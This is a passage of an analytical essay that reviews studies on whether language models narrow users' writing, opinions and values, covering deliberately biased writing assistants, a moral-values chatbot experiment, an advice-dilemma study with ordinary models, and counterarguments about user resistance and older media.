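### The argument that models standardise thought

Researchers at the University of Southern California argue that these effects will accumulate. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that models narrow language, perspectives and reasoning. In a 2026 opinion piece, Yalda Daryani, Sourati and Dehghani apply the argument to culture. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, they describe the models' outlook as "WHELM" (Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male). The table breaks the argument into steps.

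| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Models' writing and opinions vary less than people's and favour some groups | Many direct measurements |
| People who use a model produce more similar texts and ideas | Experiments, mostly with a single session |
| People keep some of the model's words when they stop using it | A short experiment and the podcast data |
| People come to reason as models do | Extrapolation |
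| New models learn from the narrower text and narrow it further | AI text is common online, but its effect on culture is extrapolation |
| Societies lose ideas and become worse at solving problems | Extrapolation |

The evidence on reasoning is the weakest part of the review. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas, but the ideas were more alike. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a model remembered less. Neither shows that people reason more alike after they stop using the chatbot. Sourati and colleagues suggest that users may come to see chatbots' step-by-step explanations as the correct way to think, which is possible but untested. Among their open questions, they note the lack of studies that follow people over time.

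The feedback loop also depends on models keeping the same habits. GPT-5 already favours "delve" much less than its predecessors. A preference for individual choice in family advice may last longer, because fewer users notice or complain about it.

### Assistants that argue for one side

Users' writing style can change without their opinions changing. A Japanese worker who sends a blunt email hasn't necessarily lost respect for her boss. Experiments on whether assistants change users' opinions have mostly used assistants that researchers deliberately biased.

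In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted toward that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, opinions moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had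 the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the assistant could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that people's moral judgements changed for two weeks after five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change them. Neutral conversations had no effect.

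An ordinary assistant does not push one answer this consistently, so these results are better evidence of what a developer could do than of what defaults already do. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues with thousands of realistic writing requests to measure which way a model leans when it hasn't been told to take a side. To test the effect of defaults, researchers could pick issues on which a model leans clearly and give people the unmodified model as a writing assistant.

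### Values after an ordinary conversation

One experiment did measure values, using models told not to recommend anything or promote any value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Participants wrote advice on each and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

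The score was the importance people gave to self-interested values minus the importance they gave to values concerning other people and society. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the conversations raised it by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with reading the summary. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. People's priorities had moved in the same direction, but they had not become detectably more alike.

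This only loosely fits the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata found in models' advice, because the increase came mainly from values such as achievement and power, whereas the self-expression side of the cultural map has more to do with personal freedom. Nobody in the experiment talked to a human, so a ten-minute career discussion with a friend might have had the same effect.

All the participants were also American, so none of these experiments tested whether a model's defaults move people from another culture toward Western values. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) quotes a warning that people in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English "may unknowingly internalize" individualist values, but that is a prediction. To test it, researchers could give each Indonesian volunteer an ordinary assistant, a locally adapted one or none for several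 months, and survey their views on family duty before, afterwards and a year later.

### Help, resistance and older media

An assistant that writes standard English benefits many people. A job applicant in Lucknow may care more about sounding fluent to an employer in London than about preserving an Indian style, and critics who tell her to keep her own voice don't risk losing the job. The USC group also accepts that models make writing easier and communication clearer. These are good reasons to correct her grammar, but not to suggest Christmas as her favourite festival. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask whether readers preferred the assisted texts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

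Users also turn down AI help. Participants in the Indian and American experiment accepted only 12.3 per cent of the suggestions they saw, and most Indians still wrote about Indian festivals. Of 139 Americans in the email study, 50 declined to generate at least one of the two drafts, and some said they wanted to sound genuine. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that people rely less on an assistant when they hear about its values. But the biased assistants shifted the views of even people who rejected every suggestion. Users also can't resist what they don't notice. "Delve" was easy to spot, but a writer may not notice that a draft leaves out a goddess.

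A third reply is that Hollywood, pop music and the internet spread American habits long before chatbots, and other cultures survived. The unassisted emails support this, because Japanese workers still wrote far more indirectly than Americans after decades of global business. Some convergence also has nothing to do with AI. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on Reddit grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, and that this convergence stopped before ChatGPT came out. Any study of long-term change therefore has to measure what models add to trends already under way.

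Comparing language models to older media is less apt for private decisions. An American film may show a woman in Jakarta what it looks like when someone else leaves home, but a language model can answer questions about her own parents and draft the message telling them she is leaving.
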